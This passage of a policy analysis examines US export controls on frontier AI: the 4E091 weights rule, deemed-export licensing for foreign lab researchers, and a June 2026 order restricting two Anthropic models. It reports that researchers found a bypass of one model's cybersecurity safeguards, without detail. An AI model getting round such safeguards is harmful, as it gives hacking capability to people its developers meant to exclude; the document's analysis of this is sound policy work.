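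A cautious provider might have turned the customer away before training began, because it could have been liable for something the customer did months later and BIS would have presumptively denied a license for the parent company. BIS could therefore have prevented some training runs in Texas without regulating training.

The provider could still agree if the customer kept the weights in the United States and let its parent use the model over a network, which the rule did not restrict. The warning did not apply to American frontier labs, because their headquarters and parent companies are in the United States. Microsoft or Amazon could have continued to train their models without asking where the weights would go.

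BIS imposed a stricter condition on "validated end users", companies that it approved in advance to receive large quantities of chips for data centers abroad. According to the text in AGORA, such a company and its affiliates could not train a model above the threshold outside the favored countries without BIS's permission. They also could not train one as a cloud service for a customer headquartered outside those countries. Read literally, the second restriction applied wherever the chips were, including in the United States. An American cloud company that wanted the streamlined approval would have had to give up some training work there.

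BIS came closest to restricting training inside the United States through a condition that companies accepted in return for something they wanted, as with key recovery in the 1990s.

### Why the government dropped the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended the control mainly as a protection against theft. Developers build in safeguards so that their models refuse requests for help with weapons, and someone who has the weights can remove those safeguards more easily. BIS warned that a terrorist organization that obtained the weights could gain permanent access to all of the model's capabilities. Slowing the spread of each generation of models would also give the government time to understand its risks and develop protections.

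The Trump administration objected to the rule as a whole. In its announcement of May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department called the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted the United States to maintain "global AI dominance". It also cited "burdensome" regulatory requirements, according to the data company Kharon. Nvidia had argued in January that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. Morrison Foerster reports that foreign partners and allies protested, as did industry.

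These objections were stronger against the chip provisions, which would have affected buyers in most of the world, than against 4E091. Few companies had trained a model above the threshold, and American labs could still use their own secure data centers abroad. The objections also did not address the argument about theft, though a critic could reply that the control did little to prevent theft because it left the copies in the United States unprotected.

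### From non-enforcement to removal

4E091 remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for 18 months after May 2025, though many accounts treat the rule as having ended that month. Kharon reported that BIS had "scrapped" it, and AGORA labels it defunct.

The confusion began when Commerce issued two versions of its announcement. It said on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. Commerce later explained that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule.

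In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, to examine the announcement. GAO's general counsel found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until Commerce completed a new rulemaking. The general counsel also concluded that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.

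The law firm Pillsbury observed that companies had to decide for themselves how much of the rule to follow. A lab that sent controlled weights abroad in this period may have broken a regulation that officials had promised not to enforce. BIS might have resumed enforcement with another announcement, because the rule was still in the regulations. The uncertainty also affected older chip controls that the Diffusion Rule had moved to a different section. According to Holland & Knight (2026), BIS had to answer questions about whether one of them still applied.

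On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule, which it had earlier described as rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion Rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS had withdrawn the draft by mid-March, as the same blog reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). 4E091 was still in the regulations when the government acted against Anthropic that June, but the government relied on other authority.

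The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026, as part of its rule on remote access to chips. BIS did not mention model weights when it announced the rule. To control them as a class again, it would have to write a new entry, which it could do quickly.

### What a new control would have to change

BIS could lower the threshold. The cluster in the earlier example would reach 10^25 operations in about three days, so a control at that level would cover many more models. But BIS would also have to drop or narrow the exclusion tied to open-weight models. By January 2025, Meta had published a model trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the exclusion would have exempted many of the closed models that a lower threshold would otherwise cover. A lower threshold would also restrict only exports of the weights, so the lab in Texas could keep training at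 any scale.

Removing the exception for employees would have a more direct effect on labs. Each foreign engineer with access to the weights might then need a license, depending on their country. A lab could respond by letting fewer people see or copy the weights, which it may want to do anyway to prevent theft. Its foreign engineers could still work on the training code, which 4E091 did not cover. To slow their work further, BIS would have to control the code too, which would invite a stronger First Amendment challenge.

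Only a license requirement that applied before a lab created the weights could stop a training run directly. BIS issued the 2025 rule under its powers to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers and to keep a list of controlled items. ECRA also lets BIS take "any other action necessary to carry out" the statute, provided no other law prohibits it. The government could argue that this clause allows it to require a license before training because the weights might be stolen.

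A lab would answer that this clause helps BIS regulate exports but does not let it regulate anything else. Before training, there are no weights to export, and the lab may never intend to send any abroad. A court would probably find the lab's reading more convincing, especially since AI is not on ECRA's list of regulated activities.

BIS would have a stronger legal position if it made a limit on training a condition of some other approval, as it did for validated end users. A lab could challenge a condition with so little connection to the export, but it would risk losing the approval. A lab that needed no approval from BIS could refuse the condition and continue training.

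## Licenses for foreign researchers at US labs

Many of the people who build frontier models in the United States are citizens of other countries. If BIS required a license before a lab could show them its training code, the lab would have to keep each of them away from that code until BIS approved. This would apply even to work done entirely in the United States, because showing source code to a foreign person there already counts as an export. The 2025 control on model weights largely avoided this problem by exempting regular employees, but BIS could leave that exemption out of a new control.

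### When a lab needs a license

A researcher on a student visa, an H-1B (the main visa for skilled workers) or another temporary visa is a foreign person. The researcher's most recent citizenship or permanent residency generally determines which country's rules apply. If that status is unclear, the Bureau of Industry and Security looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to its *Deemed Export FAQs*.

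A lab needs a license to share code or technology with a foreign researcher only if it would need one to send the same material to the researcher's country. Training code and model weights do not currently appear to have their own entries on the Commerce Control List, so a Chinese engineer can usually work on both without a license. To change that, BIS would have to write a new entry or send the lab an is-informed letter.

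Labs already need a license to share even unlisted code with some visiting researchers. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations, including several Chinese universities, that need a license to receive American items. If a visiting researcher is still employed by one of these organizations, BIS treats a release to the researcher as a release to the employer. A researcher who has left such an organization is subject only to the ordinary rules for their country.

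### The application

The lab must submit a separate license application for each foreign researcher. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returns any application that names more than one person, according to its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). The lab submits the researcher's passport, visa and work authorization, and a résumé that covers degrees, jobs, publications and military service and explains any gaps.

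A letter of explanation describes the code or technology, where the researcher will see it and what they will do with it. "For research purposes" is not specific enough. The license covers only the work it describes, which could be awkward for an AI lab, where people often change projects. The lab must also submit a technology control plan, which sets out how it will keep controlled material from people without a license.

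BIS has nine days for its initial review of a license application. It may then refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. Senior committees settle any disagreement. BIS must decide the application or refer it to the President within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the lab to answer questions.

BIS's stated policy is to approve an application if the lab accepts the license conditions and there is no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorized people or uses. The standard conditions require the researcher to promise in writing not to pass on the technology without authorization. The lab must report each year on the researcher's job and immigration status. The license lapses if the researcher's visa or work authorization does, and is no longer needed once the researcher gets a green card.

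### How many licenses BIS grants, and how fast

Deemed-export licenses are a small part of BIS's work. In 2021 it approved 281 for Chinese nationals, 182 for Iranians and 99 for Indians. The fifteen nationalities with the most approvals received about 720 in total, or roughly 2 percent of all the licenses BIS grants in a typical year.

In its annual reports, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives processing times and refusals only for all export licenses combined. The *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* shows that BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application that year. It approved 85 percent of applications, returned 13 percent without a decision and denied 2 percent. The average processing time had risen to 62 days by 2025, according to the *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

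Applications involving China take longer and fail more often. Shepardson reported for Reuters that they took about 77 days on average in fiscal year 2022, compared with about 40 for all applications. In calendar year 2022, BIS and its partner agencies reviewed 5,064 China-related applications, including deemed exports, and denied or returned about 26 percent, according to UrduPoint's *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022*.

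Companies describe much longer waits. In early 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies surveyed 31 exporters, most of them large semiconductor companies. Its report, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, says that 56 percent put their average wait at more than 180 days and that some complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports. The US-China Business Council also heard from 31 companies that July. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng 2026) reports that 35 percent cited delays in deemed-export licenses. Companies also described rejections they considered unjustified and difficulty recruiting foreign nationals.

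Both surveys are small, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. But BIS's average can also mislead because it covers only finished applications, so one that officials hold for a year does not raise the average until they decide it. In a July 2026 letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), BIS's critics complained that applications were piling up and that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff.

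### Chinese engineers at chip companies

American chip companies have had both slow licensing and an exemption from it. Under the first Trump administration, the wait for approvals for Chinese nationals at companies including Intel, Qualcomm and GlobalFoundries grew from a few weeks to six to eight months. The delays affected hundreds of jobs, according to Lin's *US chipmakers lament slowing license approvals process for hiring Chinese nationals*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. The companies risked losing important candidates, but they kept designing and making chips.

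When BIS restricted advanced chip technology in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports from the new license requirement. An American company could therefore show a Chinese engineer in California technology that it could not send to China without a license. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) reports that BIS and the agencies it consulted had concluded that requiring licenses for deemed exports could damage American companies' innovation and technological leadership.

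The inspector general, who audits the department, warned that the exemption could let the technology reach China's military. BIS then asked the public for comments and kept the exemption, which most commenters supported. Some warned that licensing would disrupt companies' planning and force them to remove experienced employees.

BIS relied instead on the companies to control access. It told the Commerce Department's inspector general that the companies limited who could see sensitive technology, vetted employees and had them sign nondisclosure agreements. But BIS had no program to check whether these measures worked, according to the Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024).

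A company that needs licenses must separate its staff more strictly. BIS expects a technology control plan to cover physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. At an AI lab, this would mean separate code repositories, restricted meetings and perhaps separate offices. The lab would also have to restrict internal chat and documents, since an engineer who cannot open a file may still learn its contents from a colleague's message.

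BIS's reluctance to require licenses for foreign chip engineers suggests that officials expect such controls to hurt American companies. That harm makes the controls unattractive to a government that wants US labs to stay ahead, but one that wanted to slow the labs down might see it as a reason to use them.

### How many AI researchers are foreign persons

Frontier labs do not generally publish their researchers' immigration status, and the available figures do not measure it directly. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 percent of leading AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States, so almost two-thirds had earned it abroad. But the estimate includes university researchers, and many of those with foreign degrees are now US citizens or permanent residents, who would not need a license.

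At the low end of the range, the Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that H-1B holders make up 4.3 percent of the American AI workforce. This figure is probably too low for a frontier research team because it covers a much broader workforce and leaves out people on student visas, O-1 visas for extraordinary ability and other temporary visas.

Visa filings show that labs are recruiting abroad, but not how many of their researchers are foreign:

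- Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, certified H-1B labor applications rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI, according to Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026).
- At Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple, more than 80 percent of the applications certified for new H-1B petitions in fiscal year 2025 were for AI-related occupations, the National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) found. Its definition is broad, since 60 percent of the five companies' applications were for software developers.

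A labor application is an early step in getting a visa, and not every application leads to a new employee.

Top Chinese researchers tend to stay in the United States, according to a study described in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). The longer they stay, the more likely they are to have a green card, so a license requirement would probably affect recent graduates more than senior staff. But per-country limits on green cards make Chinese and Indian citizens wait years longer than most others. The Chinese researchers whose license applications BIS is most likely to delay are therefore also likely to remain foreign persons for longer.

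Foreign persons could plausibly make up a tenth to a third of a frontier team. The number who needed licenses would also depend on the control, since a requirement limited to China and other arms-embargoed countries would affect fewer people than a worldwide one.

### A team of 300

Suppose a lab in Texas has 300 people working on its next model, and 60 of them suddenly need licenses to see its training code. The lab sponsors most of their visas, so it can identify them quickly. This is much easier than checking the nationality of millions of customers, which Anthropic could not do in June 2026.

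| Time since the requirement | What has probably happened | People with full access |
|---|---|---|
| First day | The lab has cut off 60 people's access to the code and related documents | 240 |
| One week | Colleagues have taken over urgent work, and the lab has filed many of the 60 applications | 240 |
| One month | BIS has decided few applications, if any | About 240 |
| Six months, with ordinary licensing | BIS has approved 85 percent of the applications | 291 |
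| Six months, if BIS delays or refuses | The lab has no licenses | 240, plus any new hires |

The first week would be the most disruptive. Engineers at a lab often share one large codebase, so the lab would have to decide which parts the control covered or close all of it to the 60 researchers. It would also have to restrict its AI coding tools, which could otherwise show controlled code to a foreign engineer. Ten employees who each prepared one license application a day would finish all 60 in six working days.

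A run already in progress could continue, with the remaining engineers watching for faults and restarting it when necessary.

The effect on the next model depends on how much the missing researchers contribute. Suppose that the project would take the full team six months, or 1,800 person-months. If everyone contributes equally:

- **No licenses:** 1,800 ÷ 240 = 7.5 months, a delay of six weeks.
- **51 licenses after two months:** the team of 240 does 480 person-months of work in the first two months. The remaining 1,320 take 291 people about 4.5 months, so the project takes about 6.5 months in all.

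The 60 might instead be the lab's best researchers. If each does three times as much work as a colleague, the project takes 6 × (240 + 3 × 60) = 2,520 months of an ordinary team member's work. Without the 60, the other 240 finish it in 2,520 ÷ 240 = 10.5 months. Even on this pessimistic assumption, with no licenses or new staff, the lab finishes the model four and a half months late.

This arithmetic leaves out bottlenecks. If seven of the ten people who understand the lab's distributed training system were on visas, it might be weeks before the other three could safely start a new large run. The calculation also applies only if staff time is what limits the project. If the project is waiting for chips, losing some staff will matter less.

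### Whether training would stop

The case that a license requirement would amount to a halt in training rests mainly on bottlenecks within labs. A small lab might depend on a few foreign researchers it could not replace quickly. A large lab would have more people to fall back on, but also more code, documents and internal tools to keep from unlicensed researchers.

The licensing system could also become overloaded. If five labs each applied for 200 people, BIS would receive 1,000 applications, more than the roughly 720 deemed-export licenses it approved for the leading nationalities in 2021. BIS could move staff from other work, but officials would still have to assess each person. Officials could also leave the applications undecided. A lab could ask a court to enforce the 90-day limit, but that would take time too.

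Even so, most labs could probably continue with teams of US persons, which can include immigrants with green cards. American companies already do classified defense work under stricter limits on who may take part. When Google hired staff from the AI startup Windsurf in 2025, some had to wait weeks or longer for their visas to transfer, according to The Information. Their colleagues started new projects without them.

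The foreign researchers could still contribute by testing models through an interface that reveals no controlled code, collecting training data, or working on research the lab intends to publish. They could probably also answer American colleagues' questions from memory, since a deemed export requires a release *to* a foreign person. But the lab would have to make sure that the colleagues revealed nothing controlled in return.

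The fundamental research exclusion would not cover foreign staff's work on secret training methods, but a lab could publish its less sensitive tools so that everyone could keep improving them.

AI systems make missing engineers easier to replace than they would have been a few years ago. They now write most of the leading labs' code, and an AI system is not a foreign person, so an American engineer can have one explain or rewrite a missing colleague's work. They are less useful for deciding which experiments to run or judging whether a strange result matters. Those skills may be concentrated in a few senior researchers, some of whom may be on visas.

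A license requirement for foreign researchers would probably delay a large lab by weeks or months. It might stop a small one from starting new training runs for a while. BIS could achieve a lasting halt only by also preventing the remaining US persons from training models, and the deemed-export rules give it no way to do that.

The requirement could also interfere with safety work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government. In June 2026 the government barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models, but later exempted the employees. A lab that lost a fifth of its safety researchers might continue training with fewer people checking the results.

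### Hiring by citizenship

Federal law generally prohibits a lab from hiring only American citizens to avoid needing export licenses. Employers may not discriminate by citizenship status against citizens, refugees, asylees or most green card holders. The law makes an exception if another law or regulation requires the discrimination, but the EAR do not, since they let all these people see controlled code without a license. BIS also tells employers in its FAQs that the EAR do not regulate hiring.

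The ban on citizenship discrimination in hiring does not cover people on temporary visas, but other civil rights laws prohibit discrimination by national origin. A lab without the necessary license could restrict a Chinese citizen's access to code, but it could not lawfully remove an American citizen from the same project for having been born in China.

Even checking employees' immigration status can lead to penalties. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it had improperly required some green card holders to show foreign passports. The company had combined its export-control checks with the paperwork that proves a new employee may work in the United States. A lab that had to sort its staff by status within a day could easily make a similar mistake.

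These laws limit how a lab can respond, but it can still form a team of US persons. It can assign current staff to controlled work based on whether they need a license, and it can keep recruiting from everyone who does not need one.

### Work that moves abroad

A lab might move foreign researchers who cannot work on its code in the United States to its London office. Sending them the code there would be an ordinary export, and the lab would need a license if the control applied to the United Kingdom. Under a worldwide control, the lab could not send the code to any other country without a license.

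The lab could instead let its foreign researchers build a new codebase abroad, much as RSA Data Security developed strong encryption in Australia in the 1990s. This would be slower and more expensive than writing encryption software. The new team could not use controlled American code, and it would need thousands of advanced chips, which BIS could refuse to license for export to many countries. A lab would probably do this only if it expected the restriction to last.

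Individual researchers could leave more easily. Ten years ago, a Chinese AI researcher had few opportunities to work at the frontier in China, but the country's companies and universities have rapidly caught up, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A researcher shut out of an American lab's most interesting work would have more reason to accept an offer in China.

The EAR would not stop researchers who left from using their general skills elsewhere. BIS could forbid them to share controlled technology they had learned at the lab, but it would have difficulty detecting such conversations in Beijing. The restriction could therefore slow an American lab while helping a foreign competitor catch up.

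## The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models. The requirement covered foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. By that night, Anthropic had withdrawn both models from every customer. The order stayed in force for 18 days. The US government had never before used export controls against a deployed AI model, so this order is the best available evidence of how such an order affects a frontier lab.

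### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to some members of Project Glasswing, its program for trusted organizations that use its models to find and fix software flaws.

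Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The company and the administration had still cooperated on Fable 5. Anthropic told officials about the planned release several times and they did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

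Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

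At 1 p.m. Eastern time the next day, according to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not take them down. It received a letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies as an is-informed letter, the instrument BIS had used against Nvidia's H20 chip a year earlier.

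The letter required an individual license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement expressly included deemed exports and applied until further notice, and the letter threatened penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the first call and less than five hours after the letter.

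### Why every customer lost access

The letter did not prohibit Anthropic from serving Americans in the United States. If Lutnick used "foreign person" as the EAR define it, the company could also have kept serving green card holders, among others. News reports often described the order as limiting the models to US citizens, which would be stricter.

Anthropic shut everyone out because, as it later wrote, it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Blocking internet addresses outside the country would not have been enough, because the order also covered people such as a French student in Boston. To comply while staying open, Anthropic would have had to check a passport, green card or similar document for each user. It might have built a system to do this in a few weeks, but the order took effect immediately.

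Business customers would have been harder still. A bank may have thousands of employees using the model through one contract, and a software company may pass on requests from people Anthropic never deals with. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on their users' nationality.

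About 200 organizations had been using Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic had released in April. Because Anthropic knew who these users were, it could decide case by case which of them kept access, something it could not do overnight for a product it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Some organizations did keep access, and The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* names two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost the access Anthropic had promised it.

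### Two accounts of the cause

Lutnick's letter warned of an "unacceptable risk" that the models would be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The same reason would fit many export controls.

In public, officials talked more about the company's behavior. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest account in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *American Government Takes Down Claude*. Sacks argued that Fable was just Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, people who should not have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that "Dario refused", and that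 the administration then acted "reluctantly". Lawrence (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), another official said instead that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

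*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 the administration had approved for Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

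Anthropic described the order as a misunderstanding. In its statement that night, it said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It had reviewed what it believed was the underlying report and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It later found the same in tests of Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and several of its own older models. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to such bypasses. It had tried to make them narrow or hard to find, and to catch misuse through monitoring.

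Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic about how serious the flaw was. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testers later agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable 5 were extremely strong.

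This evidence does not rebut Sacks's complaint about the refusal, because a company that has advertised a model's unusual hacking abilities might reasonably pause it first and argue about the severity afterwards. But the two sides disagree about how much chance Anthropic had to do that. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. The company's source said Anthropic received a deadline but no further details of the threat in the 1 p.m. call.

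The reasons call for different remedies, so it also matters which was the real one. Anthropic could fix a flaw and remove a suspect customer, but it could not speed up the hardening of government systems, and no lab can prove that a foreign intelligence service will never use its model.

### The letters of June 26 and June 30

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. Lutnick relaxed it first for Mythos 5, in a June 26 letter to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide that model to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex covered more than 100 American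 institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. For the next four days, an engineer on a work visa at Anthropic therefore still needed a license to use Fable 5, but not to use the version with fewer safeguards.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three Anthropic commitments in Lutnick's letter: looking for and addressing security risks, working with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity.

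Anthropic's own announcement is more specific:

- It had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model produces. The classifier blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also stopped more harmless coding requests.
- It would give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test them and their safeguards before release.
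- It would quickly tell the government about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It would assign staff and a "significant compute allocation" to joint research and government testing.

The published commitments do not limit what Anthropic may train. The closest thing to a limit is the computing power promised to the government, which the company cannot use for its own models. Spencer Fane notes, however, that the specific terms have not been disclosed.

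Commerce also reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In the letter, Commerce set no criteria for doing so and did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. The government therefore keeps considerable leverage over Anthropic's next release and could try to use that leverage to ask for limits on training.

### Research and training inside Anthropic

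Neither of Anthropic's two statements reports that the company stopped, delayed or shrank a training run because of the order, and neither do the detailed accounts by Axios and by Herrera and Nolan. A company might not disclose such a change, so this is weak evidence that none occurred. The terms of the letter are more informative, because they do not restrict most of the work of training.

| Activity at Anthropic | Did the order restrict it? | What happened |
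|---|---|---|
| Selling access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, to foreign persons and abroad | Anthropic suspended it for everyone |
| Selling access to older models | No | It continued |
| Foreign employees' use of the two models | Yes | Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 on June 26 and for Fable 5 on June 30 |
| American employees' use of the two models | No | At least some work on Fable 5 probably continued |
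| Training the new safety classifier | No | Anthropic completed it during the suspension |
| Training the next frontier model | No | No interruption reported |

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the license requirement applied to the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" by name. A foreign engineer would therefore not have needed a license to keep working on a successor still in training, provided the work did not involve access to either named model. That condition could matter if Anthropic was building the successor from Mythos 5's weights or using Mythos 5 to write its training data.

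The order did affect research by taking the models away from some of the people who do it. Axios reported immediate effects inside Anthropic, where many foreign-born workers needed the models. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, said in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that this might make the order, by accident, the first regulation of "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build better AI. Nearly a week after the order, many employees still did not understand why the government had acted, according to NDTV's *US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which summarizes a New York Times report.

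Anthropic relied heavily on its models by then. The newsletter Live in the Future summarizes figures the company published on June 4. As of May, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase. In a poll of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a much lower estimate, that Mythos made Anthropic's research about 1.55 times as fast. Both estimates appear in *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose author describes it as low-confidence. The post argues that the order slowed the company's research, and says that Anthropic suspended its own access to the models. Anthropic cannot have cut off all its own access if it was testing Fable 5 and its new classifier during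 the suspension, as its announcement implies.

These estimates allow a rough upper limit on the delay. Foreign employees were without Mythos 5 for 14 days. Suppose that every researcher, American or foreign, had lost all help from AI for that time. If AI normally makes research *s* times as fast, the work lost is:

14 × (1 − 1/*s*) days

This is about 5 days of normal progress using Greenblatt's estimate (*s* = 1.55), or 10.5 days using the employees' estimate (*s* = 4). If only a third of the researchers lost access, the figures fall to between 2 and 4 days. The real loss was probably even smaller, because everyone could still use Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model.

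The calculation leaves out the time that senior technical staff spent in Washington and on the new classifier. It also leaves out a possible gain, because chips that had been serving Fable 5 were free for other work, including training, unless they were needed to serve customers who had switched to older models.

A longer order could have affected training through the company's finances. Herrera and Nolan call the controls an "existential threat" to Anthropic, which had filed to go public while rivals competed for its customers. But it had also just raised $65 billion, enough to pay for training through an 18-day gap in sales of two products, though perhaps not through several years without foreign customers.

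### Customers and other developers

The order affected customers immediately. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries, where companies had hoped to use the models to defend against AI-powered attacks. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies resented depending on decisions made in Washington.

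Many business customers also found that their contracts did not fit the situation. Spencer Fane explained that the 18-day suspension fell between a short outage, for which a customer usually gets a credit, and a long one, which might justify ending the contract. The firm advised customers to negotiate specific terms for government orders and to have a second model ready. If enough customers do so, the lab will lose more business in the next suspension because they can leave more easily.

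The order named only Anthropic, and an administration official told Axios that no other company's models were as capable as Mythos or posed the same threat. The official added that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration before release. A person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime". Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced models. It expressly rejected mandatory licensing and asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

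OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Spencer Fane says it did so after a government request. According to Axios, OpenAI had complained that the government's reviews were unsustainable. The request came without a published license requirement, but OpenAI had just seen the order against Anthropic, which had turned officials down.

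In OpenAI's case too, the government intervened only at release, after the company had trained GPT-5.6. The restriction determined who could use the model.

### Would the same standard halt the industry?

In its statement of June 12, Anthropic warned that the government's standard, applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Anthropic understood the standard to mean that a single narrow bypass justifies recalling a model. Testers can find such a bypass in every current model, so no model could stay on the market under that standard.

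The warning is sound if the government held that standard, but it seems to have applied a weaker one. The government was concerned only with models as capable as Mythos, although competitors would probably reach that level eventually. It let Fable 5 return once Anthropic had blocked the reported bypass and made its commitments, without requiring the company to prove that nobody would find another. Under the weaker standard, a developer would have to patch its model and negotiate, perhaps for weeks, but could then release it.

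Even the strict standard would apply to deployment, not training. A lab that could not release a new model could still finish training it, let its American employees use it for research, and start on the next one. Some labs might train faster for a time, since they would need fewer chips to serve customers.

In *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, Albergotti (2026) went further than Anthropic, writing that if the order reflected a general policy, it would make frontier models unprofitable to develop and "potentially even illegal", because so many foreigners work on them at every major lab. His claim about profits is plausible if the policy lasted, since no lab can keep paying for ever larger training runs without selling the results. His claim about legality is weaker, because a lab's US persons could lawfully continue the work without their foreign colleagues.

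## Whether using a hosted model is an export

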